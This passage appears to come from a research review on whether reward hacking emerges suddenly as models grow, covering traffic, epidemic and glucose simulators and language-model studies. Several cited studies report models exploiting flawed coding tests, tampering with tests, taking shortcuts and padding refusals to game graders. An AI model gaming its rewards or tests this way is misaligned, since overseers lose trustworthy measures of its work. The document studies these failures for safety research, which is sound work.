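
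Even if they are right about the threshold, behaviour need not jump there. Suppose that spending an amount m on degrading the evaluator raises the agent's score by

(B − 4)m − m²/2.

The best m is zero up to B = 4 and B − 4 after that, so the change is continuous, and an agent with a budget of 4.1 spends only 0.1 on degrading the evaluator. But if degrading the evaluator worked only when the agent spent at least 2, the agent would spend nothing on it up to B = 5 and then jump straight to 2. A minimum amount therefore causes a sudden change, just as the lack of policies between merging and stopping a car on a ramp does.

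Wang and Huang's second conjecture is that the designer's welfare may decrease just above B* if the transition is "sufficiently sharp". The conjecture does not predict that the transition will be this sharp.

### How much behaviour must change

Wahi provides bounds on how far a proxy can overstate the true reward. Let g be a policy's proxy reward minus its true reward. If the scoring error for any single output always lies within a range of width M, then moving from one policy to another changes g by at most

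M × √(d / 2),

where d is the KL divergence between the two policies' outputs. An output can be a whole rollout.

A bound of this kind limits the damage but does not predict a threshold. A policy farther from the starting point is also not necessarily worse. In one of Wahi's examples, the largest overstatement is 0.33 for a set of policies that extends to a divergence of 0.28, but 0.40 for a set that extends only to 0.013, because the second set moves towards the scorer's mistake.

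However, the bound also sets a minimum divergence for a sudden loss. If the true reward falls by 0.5 while the proxy reward stays the same, g rises by 0.5, so d must be at least 2 × (0.5 / M)², which is 0.5 when M is 1. That is roughly the divergence between an agent that uses a strategy in 25% of its runs and one that uses it in 75%, and observers would probably notice this change if they knew what to look for. The difference at any single step may still be small, because small differences accumulate over a long rollout.

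When a very large penalty in the true reward makes M 1,000, the minimum divergence is only 0.0000005, so an almost undetectable change in behaviour could cause the same loss. A sharp drop is therefore better evidence of a new strategy when the scoring errors have a narrow range than when one rare event can dominate the true reward.

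## How well the sharp drops are established

The theory allows for sudden losses, but it doesn't establish whether the 2022 experiments found any. A sceptic could object that the proxies were bad to begin with, that there were too few agents, or that the scoring and the choice of network sizes made a gradual decline look sudden. Later researchers have reused three of the four simulators, and their results support some parts of the original finding much better than others.

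### Were the proxies simply bad?

Better training on a proxy may do harm because the proxy has little to do with the true reward. Pan and colleagues tested this explanation. For a network of a given size, they took the version of the agent with the highest proxy reward during training and another from the first 1% of training. They used 30 rollouts of each version to calculate the correlation between the two rewards, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly and −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions.

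They report this test for four cases. The correlation was lower for the trained agents than for the early ones, but still high in most cases. It was negative only in the highway merge, where average speed replaces commute time. Thirty rollouts give only a rough estimate. For a measured correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. That is still precise enough to rule out that the two rewards were generally unrelated.

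The objection is still somewhat persuasive, because the merge is the clearest of the four phase transitions and its correlation is negative. Pan and colleagues also note that there was no hacking with the most highly correlated rewards and the most hacking with the negatively correlated ones.

However, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards depends heavily on the behaviour that produces the data. In the earlier merge example, commutes were shortest when the car merged at the speed of traffic. Compared with that, merging slowly lowered the mean velocity and stopping raised it. If an agent merges well in some rollouts and slowly in others, higher mean velocity goes with shorter commutes, so the two rewards have a correlation of 1. If it merges well in some and stops in others, higher mean velocity goes with longer commutes, so the correlation is −1 even though the proxy is the same.

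A high correlation within one agent's rollouts is also compatible with severe hacking, as these invented scores show.

| Agent | Proxy reward in three rollouts | True reward in three rollouts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 10, 11, 12 | 50, 51, 52 | 1 |
| Large network | 20, 21, 22 | 10, 11, 12 | 1 |

Each agent gets more proxy reward and more true reward in its luckier rollouts, but the large network averages more proxy reward and much less true reward. The test in the 2022 paper therefore can't show whether a proxy ranks agents correctly, which is what matters for reward hacking.

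### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues instead measure correlation under their base policy, weighting each state and action by how often that policy visits it. They call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation, r, is above zero.

By this measure, average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time in the merge. The proxy had a negative correlation in the 2022 test but has a positive one for human-like driving, so a designer who checked it against ordinary traffic would probably have approved it. This is the best answer to the objection that the merge result depends on a badly chosen reward.

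Laidlaw and colleagues also proved how far a correlation of this kind can protect the true reward. If an agent visits only states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, each in standard deviations of its reward under that policy. χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the agent's occupancy measure has moved from the base policy's.

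Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the agent gains 1 unit of proxy reward. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 9, it could fall by as much as 1. If r were 0.95, the true reward could not fall even when χ² is 9. A better proxy therefore lets an agent move further from ordinary behaviour before the true reward could fall, but there is no guarantee if the agent does things the base policy never does. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so their driving contains almost no information about how the proxy scores doing so.

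### How many agents and how many runs

The detection benchmark best indicates how much data there was. It contains 74 labelled agents across the four phase transitions and one harmless traffic case, with 10 to 23 agents in each. Pan and colleagues estimated each agent's true reward from 5 rollouts of 270 steps in traffic and 32 rollouts of 200 days in the epidemic.

Five rollouts are few, but probably enough to establish the sharp drop for the merge. The standard error of an average over five rollouts is about 45% of the standard deviation between rollouts, and later experiments with the same proxy found a very large gap between merging and stopping. Nobody has published a comparable gap for the lane-change proxy or the one that measures speed only near the merge.

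A more serious problem is that extra rollouts only improve the estimate for one trained agent. Two networks of the same size can learn different policies because their starting weights and their training both involve randomness. Researchers deal with this by repeating the whole training process with different random seeds. Pan and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used for each network size, or how they decided where to draw the threshold lines. They took most training settings from each simulator's original code but chose their own learning rates, which can also affect where a threshold appears.

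Results in these simulators depend heavily on the random seed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their experiments on reward repair with three seeds and later added six. The results across seeds were heavy-tailed or fell into two groups in several settings, so they discarded the two best and two worst runs at each point and averaged the middle five. This is a sensible way to compare training methods but would be a poor way to look for a threshold, because if two of the nine agents stopped their cars on the ramp, the average would exclude both.

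A single run at each size could easily mislead. Suppose researchers train networks of six increasing sizes, and the chance that a network learns to stop its cars rises steadily with size, with no threshold: 10%, 26%, 42%, 58%, 74% and 90%. With one run at each size, there is a 44% chance that every network up to some size merges and every larger one stops, which would look like a perfect threshold. With three runs at each size, the chance that all the runs show the same clean threshold is below 1%.

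In this example, each agent still adopts one of two very different strategies, but the single runs give the wrong relationship between size and strategy. Similarly, the 2022 results for the merge could be right about the two strategies even if there is no critical size at which agents switch between them.

The benchmark's labels don't settle the matter either. Seven of the ten agents for the harmless acceleration proxy are labeled problematic. Pan and colleagues never state which proxy their misweighted merge case uses, but it is almost certainly the acceleration proxy. Their only other misweighted traffic proxy concerns lane changes, which fit the other road better because its four lanes narrow to one. If the two proxies were swapped, the result would be just as odd, because the harmless one would then have nine problematic agents out of twelve.

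Only 7 of the 23 agents are problematic in the merge case where average speed replaces commute time, even though that case has the most dramatic transition. The labels are relative, so the share of problematic agents depends on which networks the researchers trained and is not independent evidence that a threshold exists.

### Could the scoring create the jump?

A similar dispute arose over language models, which seemed to gain some abilities suddenly as they grew. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring was often responsible. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of a sum right to earn any credit. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. The researchers found that most of the reported jumps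 came from a few metrics of this kind, and that some disappeared under metrics that gave partial credit.

A harsh metric can produce an apparent jump, but it isn't the only possible cause. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted performance against how well each model predicted text instead of against its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the prediction error fell below a certain value, then improved. This happened even with continuous metrics.

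The objection applies only partly to reward hacking in the simulators. The true rewards there are mostly sums of continuous quantities over time, such as commute time and acceleration, and they give partial credit at every step. A car that merges a little more slowly loses a little reward instead of being scored as a failure.

However, some of the true rewards have steep sections, where a small change in behaviour can greatly reduce the reward. Examples include commute time when traffic is near a standstill and the political cost of acting when few people are infected.

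One way to check whether a sharp drop reflects a new strategy is to score the same agents on several measures, including some without steep sections. For the merge, researchers could record the average speed of the ramp cars and the share that reach the highway. If a car goes from 20 m/s to a standstill between one network size and the next, both measures will change sharply along with commute time. For the epidemic, they could record the day the government first tightens its rules. If that day moved from 30 to 28 to 26 to 24 as networks grew, but true reward collapsed between the second and third sizes, the cause would be the political penalty and not a new strategy.

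### Could the choice of network sizes create it?

A decline can also look abrupt because the networks are too far apart in size. The widest range in the 2022 experiments was a factor of ten thousand in the number of weights. If ten networks were spread evenly over that range, each would have about 2.8 times as many weights as the one before, and a smooth decline between two neighbours would look like a sudden drop.

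This may not matter in practice, because a loss that arrives within one tripling of network size is sudden by most standards. But it does matter for any claim about how the loss happens. Consider eight networks, each twice as large as the last, with these invented true rewards:

50, 49, 51, 48, 30, 13, 12, 11.

The best step function, with one level before the drop and another after it, has a total squared error of 250. A smooth curve does much better. If x is the number of doublings from the smallest network, then

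true reward = 12 + 37.5 / (1 + e^((x − 4)/0.25))

has an error of about 5. A straight line has an error of 356, so a steady decline is clearly wrong. If the researchers had not trained the fifth network, though, the step would have an error of 7, and the smooth curve would be hardly any better. The whole case against a step rests on the one network in the middle.

Even that network's result is ambiguous, because a true reward of 30 could be the average of several runs, half scoring about 49 and half about 12. The individual runs near the drop are therefore more informative than the averages.

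| What happens as networks grow | Average near the drop | Individual runs near the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour worsens steadily but quickly | Intermediate | Intermediate |
| The exploit becomes more likely | Intermediate | Some good, some bad, none between |
| All agents switch at a critical size | Jumps from good to bad | All good below it, all bad above it |

A proper test would need more networks close to the apparent threshold and perhaps ten runs of each. The smooth curve has an extra parameter, so it will nearly always fit the original data at least as well as the step. Researchers could therefore fit both to some of the runs and see which predicts the rest better. They should also let a computer choose the position of the step, then repeat the search many times with the rewards shuffled among the networks, to see how large the steps that appear by chance tend to be.

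### The same simulators, with more runs

The 2022 paper does not report repeated runs, but Laidlaw and colleagues later trained five agents on each proxy. The table repeats the median true rewards given earlier and adds the network sizes and, for agents trained on the proxy, the standard deviation across seeds.

| Simulator | Policy network | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
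|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge | 4 layers of 512 units | −2,280 | −57,380 ± 3,530 | −930 |
| Epidemic | 2 layers of 128 | −12.3 | −29.6 ± 6.9 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | 3 recurrent layers of 64 | −72,600 | −599,000 ± 1,600 | −43,400 |

In traffic, the loss is about 16 times the standard deviation, so bad luck in training can't explain it. In glucose control, the loss is more than 300 times the standard deviation, though with the roles of cost and health reversed. In the epidemic, it is only about 2.5 times the standard deviation, so comparing one small network with one large one is much less convincing there.

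The last column shows that large networks trained on the true reward did better than the base policy in all three simulators. This means that the proxy caused the loss, rather than a general failure of large networks to train well.

Reward repair points to the same cause. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the flawed proxy and trained a second network to add a correction to it. The network learned from simulated judgements, based on the true reward, that compared rollouts of the trained agent with rollouts of a reference policy. Each round used 361 comparisons in traffic, 1,521 in glucose control and 6,241 in the epidemic. With the corrected rewards, agents of the same size as before outperformed the reference policy in all three simulators.

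Liu and colleagues left the proxy alone and changed what the agent does with it. Their agent assumes that the true reward could be any function with a correlation of r with the proxy under a reference policy, and it prepares for the worst one. After some algebra, it maximises

r × (proxy reward) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy reward)²),

where the proxy reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. A lower r makes the agent more cautious. They used 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for glucose control, so a unit of the penalty counted about 3.2, 1.0 and 0.5 times as much as a unit of proxy reward. These are not measured correlations. They came from a search for the setting with the best worst-case result, so the 0.3 doesn't mean that average speed is a weak proxy.

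With five seeds in each simulator, this method had better worst-case results than the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also found that agents trained with the older method still visited some traffic situations that the reference policy never reached. They greatly reduced these visits by more thoroughly training the network that estimates the divergence. This fits the idea that the traffic exploit lies outside ordinary driving.

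### Did anyone vary capability?

None of these three groups compared agents of different sizes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same policy networks as Laidlaw and colleagues. Liu and colleagues varied the assumed correlation and the training of the divergence estimator. Their results confirm that these proxies can cause hacking, but not that hacking begins once networks reach a certain size.

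The networks in the table are at least in the size range where the 2022 results predict reward hacking. In the merge task, the trusted agent in the detection benchmark had four hidden units, while the later agents had four layers of 512. In the epidemic task, the trusted agent had two layers of 16 units and the later ones had two layers of 128. Large networks hacked their rewards in both studies, but only the 2022 study provides evidence about small ones.

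One comparison does involve capability, though not by design. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues shortened the training to save computation and checked that agents still hacked the original proxies. The settings in the two papers imply the following amounts of experience per agent.

| Simulator | Laidlaw and colleagues | Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge | 10 million steps | 8 million |
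| Epidemic | 1.0 million | 0.38 million |
| Glucose | 50 million | 1.5 million |

In glucose control, agents still hacked the reward when their training was cut 33-fold. Any threshold in training time for agents of this size must be below the length of the shorter runs. These agents started out imitating a competent policy, so they didn't have to spend any of that time learning the basics.

The same group also trained new agents for longer on the repaired rewards. Performance held steady or improved in the traffic and epidemic tasks, but eventually got worse in glucose control. The repaired reward is still a proxy, and in glucose control longer training alone was enough to expose its remaining flaws. This result supports a link between capability and reward hacking, but provides little evidence about how sudden the loss is.

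### What happens when a penalty loosens

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to plotting true reward against capability. They penalised agents for departing from the base policy. Loosening the penalty widens the range of policies an agent can in effect adopt.

One type of penalty, the KL divergence between occupancy measures over states and actions, allows a comparison across the simulators. In traffic, halving its strength was enough to switch the median agent from merging to stopping. In glucose control, the decline was much more gradual. As the strength fell by a factor of 100, the median true rewards were

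−49,600, −48,900, −61,900, −101,200, −181,600, −364,300 and −497,900.

The contrast matches the 2022 conclusion that the drop was sharp in the traffic merge and gradual in glucose control, even though the glucose rewards are reversed. Across all types and strengths of penalty, 12 of the 63 glucose medians lie between −150,000 and −550,000, whereas none of the traffic medians were in the middle of their range.

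The epidemic results are harder to interpret. Halving the same penalty moved the median from −11.9 to −29.4, which looks like a sharp drop. The medians across all 63 settings also fell into two groups, one between −10.2 and −12.6 and the other below −17.5. But the lower group extends down to −58, with no clear trend as the penalty loosens further, and in one setting the standard deviation across seeds was 47. Agents evidently stop behaving well fairly suddenly but then do many different things, so these results look less like a switch to one new strategy than the traffic results do.

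The shape of the curve also depends on how the experimenters restrict the agent. With a different penalty, which compares the agent's choice of action in each situation instead of the situations it reaches, halving the strength moved the glucose median from −94,200 to −580,700. The same simulator and pair of rewards can therefore produce either a gradual decline or a sharp drop. A sharp drop as a penalty loosens does not guarantee a sharp drop as networks grow, because a network's small size limits what it can represent and learn without giving it any particular tendency to behave like a human driver.

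A direct replication would not take much compute. The traffic merge experiment required 300 training runs, with five seeds for each of 60 penalty settings. Testing eight network sizes with ten seeds each would take 80 runs and would show whether small networks reliably merge, whether large ones reliably stop, and what the networks in between do.

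## Whether the pattern appears in language models

Several groups have trained language models of different sizes on the same flawed reward, a comparison that the later simulator studies left out. Larger models hacked more than smaller ones in one experiment, less in another, and about as much in others.

Language models also differ from the agents in the simulators because they have already learned from a huge amount of text before anyone trains them on a reward. Pan and colleagues' agents had to learn traffic control or Riverraid from nothing. A larger language model usually starts out better at the task, so comparing models of different sizes also means comparing models with different initial skill.

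### Larger models and flawed coding tests

The best evidence for a threshold comes from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, in which Beigi, Jin and Huang trained models to solve competitive programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete test suite, with three known weaknesses that let it pass without solving the problem. A complete test suite supplied the true reward. The hack rate was the share of outputs that scored at least 0.8 on the proxy but less than 0.1 on the true reward.

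The main run used the 14-billion-weight (14B) version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model. Its proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86. Its true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the hack rate rose to about 0.65. The fall in the true pass rate was large, but the model did not switch directly from one strategy to another. For a while it wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the full ones, and outright hacks became dominant later. The highway merge seemed to have no such intermediate stage.

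Beigi and colleagues then repeated the training with smaller models. The last column below shows what the hack rate would be if it rose by the same amount each time model size doubled.

| Size | Final hack rate | Steady rise per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 7B | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 14B | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The researchers describe the pattern as threshold-like because the smallest model hardly hacked. But the three results lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The hack rate rose by about 0.18 per doubling between 1.5B and 7B and by 0.17 between 7B and 14B. A jump at 2B followed by a slow rise would fit the same three points, so they provide almost no evidence about how sharp the change is. The researchers list a 32B model in their set-up, but the size comparison stops at 14B. A 3B model would be more useful for finding a threshold,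 since any jump probably lies between 1.5B and 7B.

Model size probably does affect the hack rate, whether gradually or abruptly. Base models from three families, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, ended with similar hack rates of 0.45 to 0.50, so the result is not peculiar to Qwen. The difference between 7B and 14B is less certain. The 7B figures match those of the base model, while the 14B model had already had instruction tuning (extra training in following requests), and some of the increase may come from that tuning.

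Larger models may also hack more without earning less true reward. The size comparison reports hack rates but not true pass rates. If the 1.5B model solved only 10% of the problems, its final true reward was slightly below the 14B model's 0.12, even though it hacked far less. A small language model may avoid hacking and still perform poorly, unlike the small networks in the highway merge.

A small model could also look safe because training ended before it found the exploit. All sizes had the same training budget, and even the 14B model did not hack steadily until about step 164. However, Beigi and colleagues describe the 1.5B model as having converged.

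### A signal that came before the hacking

Beigi and colleagues also looked for signs that a model could recognise an exploit before it used one regularly. At each stage of training, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests and failed the full ones. They asked it whether each program was correct, whether an incomplete test suite would accept it, and what would explain any mismatch. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Their signal was the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

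In the 14B run, the signal passed 0.35 near step 124, and the hack rate reached a sustained 0.25 near step 164, about 40 steps later. The length of this lead depends on the two thresholds. The researchers chose 0.35 as a descriptive threshold and found the same order with nearby values. The signal also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. The hack rate 20 steps later averaged 37% when fewer than 5% of outputs were hacks but the signal was high, compared with 25% when 15% to 30% were hacks but the signal was low.

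This signal also helps explain the effect of model size. At the end of training, it was 0.10 for the 1.5B model, 0.62 for the 7B and 0.78 for the 14B. This fits the version of the two-policy model in which less capable agents cannot reach the exploit. However, an answer needs a clear and specific explanation to score 4, so the 1.5B model may have scored low partly because it explains things poorly.

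Recognising an exploit is not enough to make a model use it. Among the 7B and 8B models, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 had the highest signal, 0.82, but its hack rate was only 0.48, lower than that of the other tuned models. The researchers also switched the 14B model to the true reward partway through its hacking. Its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps, while the signal stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward, the model returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Training history can therefore greatly change how soon hacking begins, even when model size stays the same.

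*SimHack* (2026) supports this. It describes a tool that predicts, before training begins, when hacking will start. The tool's predictions followed the shifts in onset when the experimenters changed the model's size, and also when they changed the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the problems.

### An earlier peak in larger models

A different effect of size appears in creative writing, where no test suite can check the result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, using another language model as a judge to pick the better of two stories. For the true reward, they used a larger 32B judge trained on Reddit votes.

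They compared a Thinking judge, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, with an Answer-Only judge, which gives just the verdict. In the table below, the judge always has 4 billion weights, and only the size of the writing model changes. Elo is a rating based on wins and losses, as in chess. The last column shows how much higher the model's best rating was after training with the Answer-Only judge.

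| Writing model | Peak in true reward with the Thinking judge | Advantage of the Answer-Only judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Near the end, about step 460 | −35 Elo |
| 1.7B | Near the end, about step 460 | +113 |
| 4B | About step 320 | +135 |
| 8B | About step 130 | +302 |

With the Thinking judge, the 8B model reached the highest peak of the four but started to decline much earlier. With the Answer-Only judge, larger models wrote better stories according to the 32B judge. The choice of judge therefore mattered more as the writing model grew. A gap of 302 points on the usual Elo scale means the better version wins about 85% of comparisons, though the 95% interval for this gap runs from 158 to 573.

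Larger models may have found the Thinking judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues warn that their curves do not identify the cause. The amount of optimisation in a training step can also vary. If a larger model changes more at each step, it will reach its peak and decline earlier even if it is no better at finding exploits. The earlier timing also does not show that the peak is sharper.

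The lack of a decline with the Answer-Only judge is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the writing models may have exploited the 32B judge too. When the 4B model trained with the 4B Answer-Only judge, 94% of its stories at the peak opened with the same line, which most readers would probably consider a flaw. Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare stories from the two kinds of training in two settings, and it chose the Answer-Only stories in 42 of 80 comparisons.

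### Experiments where size made little difference

The oldest comparison of this kind, by Gao and colleagues in 2022, found that model size had almost no effect on reward hacking. They trained models with 1.2 and 6 billion weights on the same proxy, a small model that had learned to predict a larger model's preferences. They used KL divergence to measure how far each model had moved from its starting point. True reward peaked at almost the same distance for both sizes, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also nearly the same. The larger model started out better and gained less from training.

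They had expected the larger model to over-optimise faster, but it moved a shorter distance in the same number of steps. Its peak must therefore have come later in training, the opposite of what happened with the Thinking judge. So whether a larger model fails sooner can depend on whether progress is measured in distance or steps.

Their curves were smooth. For reinforcement learning, they found that true reward followed

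R = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. This rises to a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then bends down. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the true reward peaks at about 1.8 when d is 4.5, and is still 1.1 when d is 9.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that two model sizes are too few to rule out a threshold. They also thought that stronger models might one day actively manipulate the proxy, and that phase changes could then break the trends they had found. Both of their models are tiny by late-2026 standards.

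Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended this work to include the amount of data behind the proxy. Suppose a proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and the optimised model may move at most a KL divergence of K from its starting point. In their simplified setting, the gain in true reward can be at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

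where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. Either a tight limit on movement or a shortage of data can hold the gain down. If p is 0.5 and K is not the tighter limit, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best true reward closely followed the predicted dependence on M, though for the smallest proxy a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm. The formula's slope changes abruptly where one limit takes over from the other, but its value doesn't drop. They varied the proxy's size and data but always drew answers from the same 4B model, so their law can't show what happens when the model exploiting the proxy becomes more capable.

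A newer paper, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did vary the size of that model. It trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights to answer medical questions. A weaker model graded their answers against a checklist, and a panel of stronger models checked the grading. At the first measurement, the panel rejected about 39% of the newly credited checklist items, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Both numbers were nearly the same for all three sizes.

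The larger models nevertheless earned higher scores from the panel. The proportion of undeserved credit did not depend on model size, but true reward rose with size. This is the harmless outcome under Pan and colleagues' comparison between agents, even though all three models learned to exploit the grader.

### Less hacking in larger multimodal models

Reward hacking decreased with model size in an experiment on multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about pictures and refuse risky ones. They tried three proxy rewards. The outcome-only reward scored the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The answer-aware reward also checked for keywords from a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for whether the answer mentioned things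 in the picture. A much larger model judged which outputs were hacks.

| Size | Outcome-only reward | Answer-aware reward | With keyword check for visual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less under every proxy. Under the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the improvement came by 8B, and going from 8B to 32B lowered the rate by less than one point. The choice of reward mattered about as much as model size, since the 4B model with the answer-aware reward hacked slightly less than the 32B model with the outcome-only one. The extra keyword check increased hacking at every size, probably because a model can mention objects without using the image properly.

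Training with the outcome-only reward made the 32B model worse, despite its lower hack rate. It gave a worse answer than its starting version on 54.9% of the samples, and its average score fell by 0.64 on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.98 for the 2B model. The largest model therefore still hacked its reward by Laidlaw's definition, which uses the starting policy as the baseline.

The effect of size also depended on the training algorithm, because algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into model updates. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. Between 2B and 8B parameters, the hack rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO, but stayed at 67% to 68% with RLOO and between 48% and 53% with GRPO.

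### Why released models can't settle the question

Comparisons of finished commercial models cover a much wider range of ability, but the models also differ in nearly everything else. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four developers data and programming tasks with shortcuts available. The models exploited a shortcut in 0% to 13.9% of attempts, depending on the model. Ability predicted these rates poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and o3 87.9%, but Opus never took a shortcut, while o3 took one in 11.8% of attempts.

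Post-training made a large difference. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a 671-billion-parameter base model, but R1-Zero had much more reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that the kind of training matters, but concedes that differences in capability and training data could explain part of the pattern across developers.

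Thaman also uses the term "phase transition", but for a property of the tasks. Exploits became much more common when agents had to complete five steps in a row instead of four. The fifth step was the first whose result agents could not check themselves. The models were the same at both lengths, so the jump is not a threshold in capability.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested models on hard programming problems while giving them access to the test files. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hack rates fell as coding ability rose, but across all developers there was no significant trend over time. A fixed set of problems gets easier as models improve, and Gabor and colleagues point out that the hacking may have moved to harder problems.

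### What could reconcile the results

These experiments may disagree because they used different exploits. Only capable models can use an exploit that takes skill. Any model can use one that takes no skill, but capable models have less need for it. In this invented example, each model adopts whichever strategy earns the reward more often. The hard exploit is a subtle weakness in a test suite, and the easy one is a stock answer that earns the reward on 60% of questions, whichever model gives it.

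| Model | Honest work | Hard exploit | Easy exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 5% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Large | 70% | 90% | 60% |

If only the hard exploit exists, the small model works honestly and the other two hack. If only the easy exploit exists, the small and medium models hack and the large one works honestly. Hacking can therefore increase or decrease with size even though honest ability improves in the same way in both cases. If exploits earn no true reward, true reward falls from 10% to zero as models grow when only the hard exploit exists, and jumps from zero to 70% when only the easy one exists.

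The coding experiment resembles the hard exploit, since the smallest model showed little sign of understanding the weaknesses in the tests. The multimodal experiment resembles the easy one, because any model can refuse. This match is imperfect because, under the outcome-only reward, refusing still raised the reward at every model size, so training that fully maximised the reward would presumably have made the large models refuse too. They may have hacked less because they started with better answers and training stopped before refusals replaced them.

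If this account is right, making a task harder to solve honestly should increase hacking as long as the exploit stays equally easy. Several experiments support this prediction. Thaman's harder tasks kept the same shortcuts but raised the median number of tool calls an honest solution required from 12 to 23. All 13 models exploited shortcuts more often, including two that had never done so on the standard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports the same effect for most of the five released models it tested in text-based games. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 wrote the expected outputs directly into its program on 0.7% of ordinary problems but on four of the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers.

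*Countdown-Code* (2026) found the opposite, with models hacking less on a harder set of programming problems. The paper attributes this to hacks also being harder to carry out on those problems. The effect of difficulty on hacking therefore depends on whether it hinders honest solutions more than exploits.

Capability can help with both routes, so the net effect of size is hard to guess. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang gave models with 3 and 4 billion weights permission to change the tests that scored them. Both models tried this from the first training step, but most early attempts failed because the altered tests included checks that the models' own programs could not pass. After a period of honest work, the models relapsed and used a method that succeeded. The researchers suggest that the honest work had taught the models what a passing program looks like. They saw the same sequence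 with five random seeds for each model.

Those first attempts also show that a model's starting behaviour can matter a lot. An agent in the traffic simulator has to discover by trial and error that stopping on the ramp increases its reward, whereas a language model may already tend to tamper with tests or to avoid doing so. Countdown-Code put several models through the same training, and some began to hack while others did not. Even two 7B models from the same family reacted differently when hacking began. True reward levelled off for the one specialised in code and dropped for the general one.

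The type of reward probably affects how sudden the loss is. A program that runs tests often has flaws that a model either can or can't exploit, and a model that finds one it can exploit may pass almost every test. A learned judge usually rewards features that a model can increase gradually, such as the length of an answer, much as the agent in the glucose simulator could gradually increase the insulin dose. This would explain why Gao and colleagues' curves bend smoothly, while the largest collapse in the size comparisons came from flawed coding tests. But these experiments also differ in model family, training algorithm and size range, so the explanation is still a guess.

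A direct test would be to train models of perhaps six sizes on the same problems, once with an easy exploit available and once with a hard one, and record true reward as well as the hack rate. If the difficulty of the exploit is the main reason the published results disagree, hacking should decrease with model size for the easy exploit and increase for the hard one.

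## What sharp drops mean for forecasting and monitoring

A sudden loss of true reward is hard to plan for because tests on weaker models may show no trace of it. Pan and colleagues concluded from their 2022 results that extrapolating trends is not enough on its own to keep machine learning systems safe. They argued that developers judge safety from the agents they have and project the results to stronger ones, but agents below a phase transition give little warning that one is coming. They added that once an agent is in use, developers observe its true reward only occasionally or not at all.

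Pan and colleagues support research that forecasts capabilities from trends. A single real phase transition would be enough to show that such forecasts can miss something. It is harder to say how far a developer can rely on them, because that depends on how well each premise holds.

### How a good forecast misses a drop

In this invented series, each network is twice as large as the one before, and a researcher fits a straight line to the first five.

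| Doublings in size | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 41 | 44 | 46 | 49 | 51 | 12 | 11 |
| Forecast from the line | – | – | – | – | – | 53.7 | 56.2 |

The line fits the first five networks almost perfectly (R² = 0.995). The usual 95% interval for the sixth network's reward runs from 52.2 to 55.2, but its true reward is 12. The interval accounts for noise around the line but not for the possibility that the trend breaks. A more flexible curve would do no better, because the first five values contain no information about where the drop is.

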